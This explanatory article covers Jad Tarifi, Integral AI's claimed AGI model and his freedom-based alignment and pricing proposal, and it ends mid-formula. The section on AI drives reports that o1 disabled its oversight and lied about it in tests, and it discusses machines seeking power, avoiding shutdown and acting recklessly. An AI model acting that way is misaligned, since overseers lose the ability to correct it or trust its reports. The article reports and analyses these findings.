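# Jad Tarifi and Integral AI: the claimed path to AGI and a society built on freedom

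## Who is Jad Tarifi, and why did he build an AI company in Japan?

Jad Tarifi is a Lebanese-born computer scientist who spent about nine years at Google and now runs Integral AI, a startup in Tokyo and Silicon Valley that develops AI models for robots. He founded it in 2021 with Nima Asgharbeygi, another former Google researcher. In December 2025 Integral AI announced what it called the world's first "AGI-capable" model. Tarifi's book *The Rise of Superintelligence* (2024) discusses the aim such a machine should serve and the society that could form around it.

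Tarifi's company is small, with 15 people and about $5.5 million raised to date, according to a Bloomberg story that The Star ran as *Former Google AI researcher sets up AI robotics startup in Tokyo* (2026). He says his new design for general intelligence already works. He also proposes the goal it should pursue and the price system of the economy that follows, which researchers with new designs seldom do. He has stated his definitions and dates openly enough for others to check them, which is less common in this field than it should be.

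### Some terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of writing to predict the next fragment of text. ChatGPT and Gemini are familiar examples. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. The term is most often used loosely, to mean AI that can do what people can across most fields. Acronym's *Q&A*, a newsletter interview with Tarifi, uses the consultancy McKinsey's wording, "AI with capabilities that rival those of a human". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Tarifi's definition is more about how a system learns than how much it can do. The system must learn skills it has never seen, safely and with no more energy than a human learner would use. A machine with few skills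 could therefore qualify as AGI even if one that outperforms most professionals did not.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything. Alignment means making an AI's aims and actions fit what people want, or what is good for them. In a post-scarcity economy, machines produce goods so cheaply that nobody has to work to live.

### From Beirut to Google

Tarifi, who was 42 in March 2026, faced life-and-death situations as a child in wartime Lebanon. According to The Star, he concluded from them that with AI "you need to affect the physical world, not just the digital world". He studied at the American University of Beirut and at Waterloo in Canada, worked for a year as an analyst at Capital One, and then earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Florida. Those details come from *Jad Tarifi*, a compiled profile on me.sh that is not a strong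 source. His official biographies add a master's degree in quantum computing.

The biographies give only the theme of his dissertation. Stanford US-ATMC's *Building the Pathway from Agentive AI to AGI* (2025), the notice for a seminar he gave, describes it as "brain-inspired and mathematically rigorous theories of intelligence". Papers by a "Mohamad Tarifi" from the time of the dissertation show what that probably meant in practice. No biography says that Mohamad and Jad are the same person, but the subject matches, Mohamad's co-author Meera Sitharam taught at Florida, and a 2014 paper lists Google as his employer.

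Tarifi, Sitharam and Ho (2011) state the idea most fully in *Learning Hierarchical Sparse Representations using Iterative Dictionary Learning and Dimension Reduction*. Some neuroscientists suspect that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, repeats one small circuit many times. The paper proposes a two-step candidate for that circuit.

The circuit begins with dictionary learning, which searches for a set of building blocks that can represent each piece of data as a mix of only a few of them. Given data vectors x, the algorithm looks for a matrix D, whose columns are the blocks, and coefficient vectors θ, so that x = Dθ and each θ has at most s non-zero entries. There are usually more blocks than data dimensions, so θ is longer than x, but most of its entries are zero. The circuit then compresses θ. A suitable random matrix can compress a vector of length n with s non-zero entries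 to roughly s·log n numbers, while nearly preserving the distances between vectors and allowing the original to be recovered.

A single circuit finds only simple features, so the design stacks circuits in layers. The algorithm cuts a picture or a stretch of video into small blocks, runs both steps on each, joins the outputs of neighbouring blocks and passes the result to the layer above. Higher layers therefore find patterns among the features found below them. Tarifi and colleagues tried the design on two standard image collections, one of them the MNIST set of handwritten digits, and passed the features to an ordinary classifier. They called the experiments preliminary, assumed that the shape of the hierarchy was known in advance, and left feedback, in which higher layers would guide lower ones, for later work.

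The inverse of the circuit is a circuit of the same kind, so a stack of them can in principle run backwards, from an abstract description to a picture, without losing information or growing in size. This property plausibly connects the design to his later interest in generative models, though the paper presents it mainly as a way to provide feedback.

The later work is purer mathematics. In *An Incidence Geometry approach to Dictionary Learning* (2014), Sitharam, Tarifi and Wang used the theory of rigid frameworks to work out when a dictionary of a given size exists and when only finitely many fit the data. They showed as a corollary that, with s fixed, the dictionary for points scattered at random over a sphere has to grow in proportion to the data, which means that data without structure cannot be summarised this way.

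This is respectable, specialised research, and it makes up most of the public record. The dblp database, a standard index of computer science papers, lists six items under the name Mohamad Tarifi from 2011 to 2018, counting preprints and published versions separately. All six are about dictionary learning, and none is about generative models. The biographies mention no patents.

### The first generative AI team

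That gap matters because Tarifi's best-known credential is in generative AI. Stanford US-ATMC credits him with founding and leading Google AI's "first Generative AI team", which Bloomberg dated to 2013. The University of Tokyo's International Research Center for Neurointelligence (IRCN) inflates the claim by calling the team "the world's first" on its page *Jad Tarifi, PhD*.

The larger version is hard to defend. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto used neural networks to generate images of handwritten digits in 2006, and researchers at several universities were working on generative models by 2013. The smaller version is plausible, but it rests on Tarifi's word and on biographies that cite no Google document, colleague or paper. The label must be partly retrospective. In an interview with Romero (2025), in *How AI startups can compete with the AI giants*, Tarifi said the team was after "models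 that can imagine new things", which people now call generative AI.

Tim Romero, who hosts the podcast Disrupting Japan and heads Google for Startups Japan, also introduced Tarifi as someone who had led teams working with the transformer. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer has eight authors, and he is not one of them.

Tarifi left Google partly for technical reasons. He told Romero that transformers were exciting and scaled, but were too unreliable and wasted too much data and energy for the uses he cared about. His doctoral work on the neocortex had convinced him that a better approach existed. He could have pursued it at Google, but he had robots, movement and real-time interfaces in mind, which had nothing to do with search, and he wanted "a blank slate".

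He was blunter with Acronym, complaining of "organizational inertia" and of a company more interested in "political power play" than in its professed ideals. He also called Gemini "completely incompetent". According to the newsletter, robotics was also outside Google's scope at the time. That is only loosely true, since Google owned the robot maker Boston Dynamics from 2013 to 2017, though it had not made robots a business.

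### Why robots, and why Tokyo

Tarifi's argument for robotics is about the efficiency of algorithms. He told Romero that language is already a compressed form of the world, because people abstract before they write, so even an inefficient algorithm can handle it. Raw vision is far larger and messier, so a more efficient algorithm should show its advantage in machines that have to see and act. For that reason, he called robotics "a really nice toy problem". His definition of a robot includes cars, drones and lifts. The argument is sound if Integral's models do need much less data, but he gave Romero no measurements.

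Tarifi's plan was to combine Silicon Valley, the centre of AI, with Tokyo, the centre of robotics. He told Romero that Japan accounts for about 50% of the world's industrial robot production, which is too high by current figures. The Star quotes an International Federation of Robotics estimate that Japanese companies deliver 29% of global supply. Supply by Japanese companies is not quite the same as production in Japan, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. His argument still holds, because it depends on Japan having a dense cluster of robot makers, not a majority of the market, and Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki and Mitsubishi Electric are all Japanese. Tarifi intends to supply what he thinks Japan lacks. "Japan is strong in robotics, but they're not strong in AI and compute," he told Bloomberg.

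He also thinks foreign companies overlook Japanese engineers because of the language barrier. Integral hires young people and helps them settle into an English-speaking office, which takes three to six months. Engineers in the Bay Area cost more and often leave soon after their training. Tarifi said Integral can hire junior engineers because "we are not a research lab." The design is settled, he said, and the remaining work is to build it. This is an unusual position for a company that claims a breakthrough in learning algorithms. It means the company depends heavily on a few senior people's ideas having been right from the start.

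Tarifi also had a political reason for building in Japan. He does not want one place and one "monoculture" to shape AGI, and would like the work to spread around the world.

Integral's longest-running partnership is with the car-parts maker Denso, whose subsidiary DENSO Wave makes industrial robots. Since 2021 the two companies have been teaching robots new skills by showing them demonstrations. Honda's role is less clear. Tarifi told Romero in April 2025 that Integral had collaborated with Honda, but eleven months later Bloomberg listed Honda among the firms in initial discussions with Integral, along with Toyota, Sony, Nissan and Mitsui Chemicals. Both accounts could be true if a small early project led to a new pitch.

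### Why robotics startups fail

When Romero said that almost all robotics startups fail, Tarifi replied that a small company cannot build everything a working robot needs. It makes one product, such as a picking system, and relies on an arm manufacturer for the hardware and a systems integrator for the installation. As a result, no one owns the whole product or can improve it quickly.

Manufacturers are also difficult customers. A phone factory in China can hire a worker for about $10,000 a year, which is less than the cost of the metal in a robot. This comparison is rough, since the factory pays the wage every year and a robot lasts for years. Large manufacturers also plan far ahead. Tarifi recalled asking big Japanese companies when a planned factory would start production and being told it would be 2032.

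Engineering also added to the price of every system, because until recently each task needed its own team and solution. Tarifi expects general models to reduce that cost, since one system could work across many tasks. He may be right, but Integral is seeking the kind of customer he described, and cheaper engineering does not shorten a factory's planning cycle or settle who owns the product.

The same belief in general models leads Tarifi to expect a "Cambrian explosion" of robot forms, each suited to its job. Many investors favour humanoids because robot data is scarce and a single standard body would let companies accumulate it. Tarifi told Romero that this misreads how learning works. He said people learn a great deal by watching others, and a model that understands the world can move between bodies after a little practice with each new one, which he compared to stretching before a workout.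 A model trained on ten types of robot would learn the eleventh more easily. He presented this as something Integral had found, but gave no figures for how much practice a new body takes, and the disagreement with the humanoid builders depends on that amount.

Tarifi expects the vast majority of AI companies to fail. He sees little hope for a small company that trains ordinary transformers to survive against much larger rivals, and he thinks even a new architecture gives only a head start, because "everything can be copied eventually". In his view, the lasting advantages are the relationship with users and the data from machines in service, provided the model can keep learning from it. By his reasoning, Integral's prospects depend on getting robots into use, but Denso is its only long-standing partner on record.

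### The company in 2026

In March 2026, Integral was seeking about $10 million to scale up its Genesis model and prepare it for public release later that year. Tarifi considered that enough to develop an algorithm and planned to scale further after the launch. According to SentiSense's *Former Google AI Researcher Spins off AI Robotics Startup in Tokyo*, the company's early investors were SoftBank's Deepcore, Samsung Next and IT-Farm, and Tarifi spent his last year at Google in its Tokyo office to learn about Japanese robotics.

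NeuronFeed, a startup directory, lists the $10 million as already raised, for a total of $15.5 million, and reports that Integral formally established a Tokyo headquarters in March 2026. No stronger source confirms either point. A year earlier, Romero had described the company as based in San Francisco with offices in Tokyo, although Integral's December 2025 announcement carried a Tokyo dateline. It is unclear whether the funding round closed or whether Genesis has been released to the public.

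Tarifi may also have begun to move on from Integral AI. IRCN still lists him as the company's chief executive, but introduces him as chief executive and co-founder of Superintelligence Foundry, a venture he is "currently launching". The institute calls the new venture "the next chapter in his entrepreneurial journey" but does not mention a product, investors or a starting date. It is unclear whether the Foundry will replace Integral AI or run beside it.

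## How is Integral AI's system meant to reach AGI, and what has been shown?

Integral AI's system is designed to need less data and energy than today's generative models. Tarifi told Romero that those models need enormous amounts of data because they assume very little about it. He argues that general pre-training, in which a model absorbs huge collections of text or images, now brings diminishing returns, with each further improvement taking about ten times more data and energy. He thinks transformers will keep improving and AI will pass human level, but that another design could get there with far less of both.

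Tarifi said that Integral's models do better with fewer resources and also scale along a better "slope". Researchers often describe scaling with a power law, in which a model's error is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the computation used in training. A better slope would mean a larger α. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computation cuts the error by about 11%, and if α is 0.1, by about 21%. The slope claim matters more, because the advantage would then grow with the size of the model. Integral could support it by training the model at several sizes and plotting the error, but it has published no such plot.

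Romero asked where ten times more data would come from. Tarifi said models can learn from video and sound, but that those have limits too. Labs also pay people, many of them underpaid workers in poor countries, to write new examples, but he doubts this can scale. He has most hope for models that produce their own data, and much of Integral's design serves that purpose.

### How the parts fit together

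The system is a stack of layers, like the design in Tarifi's doctoral papers. Each higher layer forms more abstract concepts from those below it, which is how Tarifi believes the neocortex works. In a kitchen, for example, low layers might pick out edges and surfaces, higher ones cups and doors, and the highest the steps for making coffee. The layers can use existing kinds of network, such as diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, or transformers. Outsiders can check this part of the design best because the doctoral papers give an algorithm for it, but Integral has not said whether its model still uses that algorithm.

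Tarifi told Romero that the neocortex tries only to minimise surprise, the gap between what it expects and what happens. In his account, other parts of the brain and body have expectations of their own, such as being fed, so hunger counts as a surprise that the neocortex has to find a way to end. This offers an answer to a familiar objection to theories of this kind, that an animal could avoid surprise by sitting in a dark room. Tarifi says he is building only the neocortex, to which people can add drives if they want.

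Integral calls the part that learns how the world behaves a universal simulator. According to the forum post *Tokyo Startup Claims It Built A Brain Inspired AGI That Teaches Itself*, the simulator combines vision, language, audio and sensor data into one internal model, which it uses to reason and predict. A robot could then predict the result of an action before taking it. Researchers call this a world model, and Tarifi compares it to an "inner theater" for experiments in the mind. He also thinks predicting video is not enough for reliable reasoning, according to the notes for *What Comes After AGI?*, an episode of the podcast *AI and the Future of Work*. This is reasonable, since a model can produce convincing pictures without tracking which objects can break or hold water. Integral has described the simulator's inputs and purpose but not its size, training data or training objective, so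 outsiders could not rebuild it.

A universal operator is an agent that plans with the simulator and acts through software, tools or robots. Robohorizon's *Integral AI Claims AGI Breakthrough With 'World Model'* compares the operator's routine to the scientific method. The operator forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment, such as moving a robot arm, and learns from the outcome.

Tarifi calls this active learning and considers it the key to AGI. In his example, a system asked to invent a drug would combine molecules, see how they interact, update its theory and choose the next experiment. In April 2025 he said that Integral had simple versions of this and would release a much more general one within weeks. He did not say what the simple versions had learned. Drug discovery is also a difficult case for active learning, because even a well-chosen biological experiment can take months.

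Plans can become training data as well. Tarifi's example is chess, where a beginner has to think about every move. With experience, good moves come to mind at once, and the player can plan at a higher level. A model could likewise search slowly for a good plan, train on the result and begin its next search with better guesses. Tarifi was describing reasoning models in general. A similar method has worked very well in games, where DeepMind's AlphaZero used it to learn chess and Go.

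However, a robot that trains on its own plans for tidying a kitchen needs a way to tell good plans from bad ones that is as dependable as the result of a chess game, or training will reinforce its mistakes. The newsletter Turing Post points to a June 2026 paper on AI agents, *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, which found that repeated learning cycles can collapse when a model absorbs its experience badly.

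All this learning also changes the network's weights, the numbers that store what it knows, and new lessons tend to overwrite old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and large language models still have the problem, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Tarifi says Integral has solved it. In *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?* (2025), Nikola Danaylov, who interviewed him for the podcast Singularity.FM, relays his claim that the model keeps updating its own weights without catastrophic forgetting and uses "dreaming" to consolidate its memories.

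Danaylov does not explain how the dreaming works. Stork.AI's *The Silent AGI Breakthrough?*, a vendor's blog post that contains some errors but gives the fullest account of the system, offers one possible mechanism. The model stores knowledge in layers and can limit a change to the relevant layer, so a robot that learns where someone keeps the mugs doesn't have to forget what it knows about doors. That could work for facts like where the mugs are, but it is less convincing for a skill that requires better low-level vision, because a change in a low layer affects every layer above it.

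### Tarifi's definition of AGI

Integral AI spelled out the three conditions in Tarifi's definition in its December 2025 announcement. The system must teach itself new skills without existing datasets or human intervention. It must do so safely, without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects, and the total energy used to learn a skill must stay within the human limit.

The conditions on safety and energy are meant to rule out brute force. When Romero objected that robots and software can already learn new skills, Tarifi replied that a developer can achieve this by supplying a great many examples, which is inefficient, or by letting a robot try every possible movement, which is unsafe. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September 2026 that he believed his company had reached AGI, but he left users to apply their own definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era,"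 OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Romero thought general intelligence should also involve some intention or autonomy. Tarifi defines AGI as an ability to solve problems, and says developers could add autonomy to make "autonomous general intelligence". He conceded that the distinction is slight in practice, because a user could tell the system to become as powerful as possible, and it would break that down into smaller goals until it looked fully autonomous from outside. A machine without its own drives is therefore only as safe as the goals people give it, which is why Tarifi wants to settle on one overriding aim, freedom.

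Energy is the easiest condition to quantify. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so a person who practises a skill for 100 hours uses about 10 kilowatt-hours, enough to run one 700-watt AI chip for about 14 hours. If only the brain counts, at about 20 watts, the budget falls to 2 kilowatt-hours, enough to run the chip for less than three hours. This standard is demanding but not absurd, since a small network can learn a good deal in a few hours.

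The result depends heavily on whether the comparison includes earlier learning. An adult who learns to cook has already spent years learning to see, walk and talk. Eighteen years at 100 watts comes to nearly 16,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to run the same chip for about two and a half years. Training the model beforehand on ten thousand such chips for three months would use nearly a thousand times as much energy as those eighteen years. But developers can copy a trained model into any number of robots, while each person has to learn basic skills anew. Shared among a million robots, the same training run comes to about 15 kilowatt-hours each.

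Integral has not said which of these costs count toward the total, so almost any efficient model could pass or fail depending on which ones the evaluator includes.

### From Genesis to the "AGI-capable" model

Tarifi was already saying in December 2024 that the field had everything it needed for AGI, as in the title of his earlier interview with Danaylov, *We Now Have All the Ingredients for AGI* (2024). Two months later Integral announced Genesis, a platform for creating and managing universal operators, in a release that Automation.com published as *Integral AI Unveils Genesis* (2025). The company said Genesis had mastered pouring liquids, scooping powder, cutting, picking, packing, handling wires and industrial assembly.

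This is a respectable list, because wires and powders change shape and are hard for robots to handle. But Integral gave no success rates and did not say how the system learned each skill. Genesis allows both human teaching and what the company calls "safe, intelligent trials". Integral's work with Denso relies on demonstrations, and a skill learned that way would not meet the condition about human intervention.

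Integral also made larger promises for Genesis, saying that operators would write software, design robots from scratch, and direct robotic arms and 3D printers to build them. It cited a demonstration for Honda's research arm that used planning techniques it compared to those of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Robohorizon describes the Honda task as coordinating logistics and planning systems. Integral opened applications for a private beta and set the public launch for 2025, but missed that date.

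Integral AI announced the AGI-capable model on 8 December 2025. It published a press release, a web page and what it called an interactive sandbox with demonstrations. Stork.AI found no scientific paper, code, public access for developers, standard benchmark results or energy figures. None of these appears to have followed in 2026, and no outsider appears to have tested the model.

The announcement's most important claim is that robots learned new skills in real-world environments without human supervision. The company did not name the skills or say how many robots took part, how long they needed or how often they failed. It also described the model as "still in its infancy".

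The demonstrations are more modest. In one that Stork.AI describes, an agent enters a simulated house without a map and has to answer questions, such as whether someone left a mug in the bedroom. It predicts several possible futures, picks the one most likely to answer the question, and builds a memory of the rooms so it can answer without looking again. This is a fair illustration of a world model in use. Researchers have run similar tests for years in DeepMind Lab and Meta's Habitat, so Integral could have reported a score to compare with theirs.

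Another demonstration imitates eye movements. The system identifies an object by looking at a few small patches of a picture, without processing every pixel in full detail. The idea is decades old. It saves energy each time the system recognises something, but Tarifi's energy condition concerns the energy used in learning, so the demonstration bears on it only indirectly.

Integral also used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse and one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. According to Robohorizon, Tarifi says the model started from nothing and learned both the rules and professional-level strategy by playing. Stork.AI reports that the agent began with slow search and learned from the results to choose moves quickly.

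Playing Sokoban well does not prove that a system has a world model, though. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it with model-free reinforcement learning, or trial and error without a separate simulator. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) recount in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that this network also did better with extra computing steps at the start of a game. Integral's result would be impressive if its model had needed far fewer games than Guez's network, but the company did not say how many it used.

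### How far the model meets the conditions

Integral has come closest to showing that its model can learn new skills. Learning Sokoban from nothing would be a real example, though only in one small simulated world that the company chose. The announcement claims much more, and Tarifi's comments three months later make that hard to accept in full. The Star reported that he told Bloomberg "the next step" was for a person to ask a robot to make a coffee and the robot to teach itself how. The story also lists learning without deleting earlier data among his goals, though he had said in December that Integral could already do this. He may have had a commercial product in mind, or the reporter may have compressed what he said. The simpler explanation is that the robots could not yet do these things in general.

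The safety condition is untested in public, and mistakes in a simulated house do no real damage. A robot in a real kitchen could rehearse in its simulator first, but the simulator is least reliable in the unfamiliar situations that the definition requires. A useful test would count the harmful mistakes a robot makes while it learns tasks that outsiders choose. Integral has not said what would count as harmful, and The Blaze's *NO HANDS*, a news story based largely on the press release, complained that the "risks or side effects" were unclear.

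Integral AI says its model uses energy efficiently when learning, but has given no figures. This is the strangest gap in the announcement, because the company could have measured energy use with a power meter.

### The reception

On the day of the announcement, Danaylov called it "a credible claim that AGI may have just arrived", or at least its foundation, and admitted to repeatedly saying "Wow" during the interview. He based this judgement on Tarifi's description of the system rather than a trial of it. By March 2026 he was more measured, telling Bloomberg that the company's claims were "extremely bold". He added that a firm unable to afford the prevailing approach has to invent another, which explains why Integral took the risk but is not evidence that its approach worked.

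Robohorizon was more sceptical. It liked the clear definition but objected that Integral had set its own standard and then declared that it had met it. The claim drew little attention. According to Stork.AI, Tarifi's post on X had about 565 views and six likes when a YouTube commentator recorded a video about it. Bloomberg gave the company its most prominent coverage, but treated it as a robotics startup looking for customers in Japan, and the version of the article in The Star does not mention AGI.

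Researchers had good reason to ignore the announcement, because it contained little they could test. But the ideas behind it are not eccentric, since larger groups are working on most of them.

### World models and continual learning elsewhere

General Intuition, a startup that trains on video games, also combines a world model with a model that chooses actions. Its world models can keep track of places that are out of view and transfer behaviour from games to real-world video, according to the notes for *World Models & General Intuition*, a podcast interview with the company. The research firm Sacra puts its total funding at about $454 million after a round in June 2026, roughly eighty times what Integral had raised by March of that year. Tarifi would argue that a better algorithm needs less money, and he may be right, but he has not yet compared the two approaches on the same test.

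Several groups have published methods for reducing forgetting that resemble what Tarifi describes. Ali Behrouz, a researcher at Google and Cornell, updates different layers of a network at different rates, so that some adapt quickly while others preserve core knowledge. He has also worked on a form of "sleep" in which a model consolidates its memories, as he explained on The Cognitive Revolution's *Nested Learning* (2026). Giri Krishnan's *Not Just After One* (2026), a paper listed by the aggregator PulseAugur, reports that sleep-inspired replay prevents catastrophic forgetting after a series of tasks. These results make Tarifi's "dreaming" more plausible but less distinctive.

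Researchers disagree about how hard the remaining problem is. In a position paper listed by the Montreal institute Mila, a large group of specialists call forgetting a persistent challenge for methods that keep updating one model's weights. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, argues that the field spent years on the wrong problems. In a monograph discussed in Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?*, Yueyang Liu and colleagues argue that a system has to discard some information to keep learning.

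Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, comes closest to sharing Tarifi's optimism. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, and has co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from experience. But he and his co-founder Khurram Javed consider synthetic data a big mistake. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world. Their objection applies to Integral's system when it trains on its own plans, but much less when its operators learn from real-world experiments.

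## What would he have a superintelligence aim for, and what society would follow?

Tarifi wrote *The Rise of Superintelligence* to answer these questions and self-published it on 28 November 2024. It is the first volume of his Freedom Series, according to Freedom Series Tour's *Envisioning a Positive Future with AGI*, the notice for a book talk in Tokyo in January 2025. The biography that Danaylov printed that December describes a "four-volume guidebook", as if the series were complete, but the other three volumes do not appear to have been published. Tarifi has also made the argument in interviews, where his hosts pressed him on its weak points.

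Tarifi starts from the claim that an AGI would want nothing of its own, so people must agree on a highest aim to give it. He proposes freedom, in a special sense, as that aim, and an economy whose prices would keep everyone moving towards it.

### Would an AGI have drives?

Tarifi says an AGI built only as a neocortex could still take on its owner's drives and work as an extension of that person. Romero wondered whether robots might develop something like pain, since they can break, and Tarifi replied that a thing can break without feeling anything.

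After the recording, Tarifi told Romero that AI researchers keep attributing motives drawn from people, animals and game theory to AGI, with no reason to think they apply. Animals have drives because their ancestors had to survive and reproduce. An AGI has no such history, so he thinks it will have no drives unless people put them in.

Romero was not convinced. He thought drives might emerge along with intelligence, perhaps because the training data and the tasks people set reflect human motives. He cited tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the model o1 learned that it might be shut down, and in about 5% of cases disabled its oversight and then lied about it. This is weaker evidence of a spontaneous survival instinct than he suggested, because Apollo had told the model to pursue a particular goal.

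The result fits better with Tarifi's own concession that a high-level goal produces subgoals. A machine trying to cure a disease needs computers, money and laboratories, and it cannot finish if someone turns it off. Gaining power and avoiding shutdown would help with almost any ambitious goal, so a machine can come to pursue them without anyone designing it to. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that most goals reward an agent for keeping its options open. Anthropic found in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that some of its Claude models had pursued their tasks recklessly, though nobody had tried to give them a drive to do so.

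Tarifi is therefore probably wrong to find the absence of built-in drives very reassuring. But his next step still holds, because if ambitious goals tend to produce dangerous subgoals, the choice of the highest goal matters even more.

### Agreeing on freedom

Tarifi told Romero that people must solve the harder problem of "aligning humans" before they can align AI. He knows this has gone badly before, since several movements of the early twentieth century promised equality and a good life for all but ended in tragedy. In an earlier conversation, AI and the Future of Work's *Jad Tarifi, Integral AI CEO and former Google Research team lead*, he said philosophers had reacted to these failures by abandoning the search for an objective morality. That oversimplifies, since many philosophers still defend one, but he is right that a powerful machine would make the question more urgent.

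He described three layers of rules to the podcast's host, Dan Turchin. Some rules would be universal, and the AI would never break them. Each culture would add its own, so an AI in Japan might put more weight on social harmony and respect for the elderly than one in the United States. Individuals would set the rest for themselves. If the layers conflicted, universal rules would come first and individual ones last.

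Turchin objected that the scheme gives "god-like powers" to whoever writes the rules. Tarifi agreed, but said that people already have such powers and have to use them responsibly. He thought everyone should make the decision together, but did not propose any way to do so.

Tarifi thinks people could share the aim of freedom, by which he means agency, not the absence of constraints. An agent perceives, decides and acts, and if it has a body, it must also maintain itself. Tarifi extends each ability without limit, which gives infinite knowledge, benevolence, infinite power and infinite vitality. He told Turchin that vitality at this limit means everlasting life, and that goodness means causing as little harm and waste as possible. Nobody can reach this ideal, which he called "a point at infinity" that shows which way to go.

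The four parts form a loop in which each strengthens the others. For example, a medical researcher who learns more can choose better treatments, and if those treatments keep her healthy, she has more years to learn.

Benevolence fits less well than the other three. Tarifi derives it from the ability to make good decisions, but a decision can be good because it is effective or because it is kind, and a skilled fraudster makes many decisions that are only effective. Without benevolence, a well-informed tyrant who never dies would fit the loop. Tarifi therefore needs another reason to include it, and he looks for one in evolution and in the theory of free energy.

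### Evolution, free energy and benevolence

Tarifi restates evolution as a tendency for freer systems to survive, because an organism with more agency has more ways to stay alive. Romero replied that mass extinctions have wiped out complex animals such as the dinosaurs and spared phytoplankton, the drifting microbes that live on sunlight. His example is not quite right, since the extinction that killed the dinosaurs also killed most species of chalk-forming plankton. But it killed nearly all large land animals too, and bacteria, which have very little knowledge or power, have outlasted almost everything else.

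Tarifi accepted the point and said that freedom has to be defined over several time scales. A dinosaur was free over a season but not over the millions of years in which an asteroid might arrive. Romero later called "survival of the fittest" a tautology, because the fittest are whatever survives, and Tarifi agreed. Using several time scales answers the objection to Tarifi's theory, but if he extends the time scale whenever a capable species dies out, his theory is a tautology too.

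His second argument starts from free energy, which is roughly the gap between a system's model of the world and the world itself. The neuroscientist Karl Friston made the idea well known in brain science. In a standard form,

F = D[q(s), p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

where o is what the system observes, s is the hidden state of the world and q(s) is what the system believes about that state. D measures how far those beliefs are from the best ones the evidence allows. The last term is surprise, which is large when the system observes something its model made unlikely. D is never negative, so F can never be smaller than the surprise. A system that cannot calculate its surprise directly can still limit it by keeping F low.

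Tarifi describes two ways to reduce the mismatch between what someone expects and what she finds. If she expects a warm room and finds it cold, she can update her model, which he calls perception, or light the fire, which he calls action. He admits that nothing in this account specifies what goals a system should have.

Tarifi's argument for benevolence depends on long-term consequences. Someone who gains freedom by wrecking the surrounding ecosystem does well for a while and then suffers with everything else, so a system that keeps free energy low on every time scale has to look after the whole ecosystem. Tarifi says a benevolent agent can pursue its own good and everyone else's at the same time.

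This is a fair argument for prudence among creatures that depend on each other. It is much weaker for a superintelligence, which might run its own factories and power plants and not need people. It also gives no reason to make anyone free. A farmer can look after a herd for decades without giving the animals any say, and a dictator can reduce surprise by making his subjects predictable. Tarifi can still recommend benevolence as a moral choice, but he has not derived it from physics or biology.

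### The Alignment Economy

Tarifi would make freedom every AGI's highest intention. Each person would have agents to carry out requests, and all the agents would share that intention. According to Danaylov, an AGI would simulate several futures and choose the actions that most increase people's collective agency, meaning everyone's ability to know, choose, act and renew themselves.

Some requests would conflict with the aim. Romero asked how an AI would distinguish a person who wants a cure for cancer from one who wants a biological weapon. Tarifi's answer to such conflicts was the Alignment Economy, in which the price of an action depends on how far it moves the world from freedom. Actions that reduce freedom would be expensive, and people would be paid for actions that increase it.

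A price is a poor defence against a biological weapon, because a rich or desperate buyer might pay it. A price too high for anyone to pay would amount to a ban. The universal rules that Tarifi described to Turchin would be a better defence, and the Alignment Economy makes more sense for the ordinary decisions those rules leave open.

He had told Turchin that money could be defined as "deviations from freedom", and that supply and demand would follow from the definition. He also expected side effects to become a huge problem once ten billion people can have machines carry out their orders. Economists call side effects on other people externalities. Their usual remedy is a tax equal to the damage, which makes a polluter take account of the people downstream.

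An example with invented numbers can show how Tarifi's price differs from a pollution tax. Suppose a landowner wants to drain a marsh for a private racetrack. The neighbours lose 2,000 units of freedom to floods, other people lose 500 because the track uses up materials and machine time, and the landowner gains 1,500. The net loss is 1,000 units, so at $10 a unit he pays $10,000. Someone who restores a marsh might give the neighbours 2,000 units and use up 500, and would earn $15,000.

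Under a pollution tax, the landowner would pay $5,000 for the materials and machine time and $20,000 for the flood damage. If the track is worth $15,000 to him, he gives up the plan. Under Tarifi's price he goes ahead, even though other people lose more than he gains, because his own gain counts twice, first as his enjoyment of the track and again as a discount on its price. Tarifi could leave the buyer's gain out of the price, but the price would then be much closer to an ordinary pollution tax.

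The payments also need funding. Charges for harmful actions could cover them at first, but if the system worked, people would do less harm and more good, so income would fall as payments rose. Tarifi did not explain in either interview how he would cover the shortfall.

Romero could imagine an AI that prices very complicated externalities, but he could not imagine people going along with it, given the history of governments and hierarchies. Tarifi agreed that this was a challenge. "So the theory makes sense," he said. "The challenge is the implementation." He conceded too little, because the theory still lacks a way to measure freedom.

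### Who measures freedom, and whose counts?

Even one person's freedom is hard to measure on a single scale. A mountaineer risks her life for something she values more than safety. To price the climb, an AGI would have to decide how much vitality is worth relative to the other parts of freedom, and she might disagree with its choice. Tarifi's scheme would also charge people more for doing unhealthy things to themselves, which many would see as a loss of freedom in the usual sense.

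Other researchers have tried to define a measurable goal of this kind. They usually start with empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. Someone who can choose among eight actions, each with a different and certain outcome, has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, while someone whose actions all lead to the same result has none. An assistant can try to increase a person's empowerment without knowing what that person wants.

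Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a different measure, based on the goals a person could reach. For each possible goal, C is the chance that the person attains it, discounted for delay. Individual power is then

I = log₂ Σ C²

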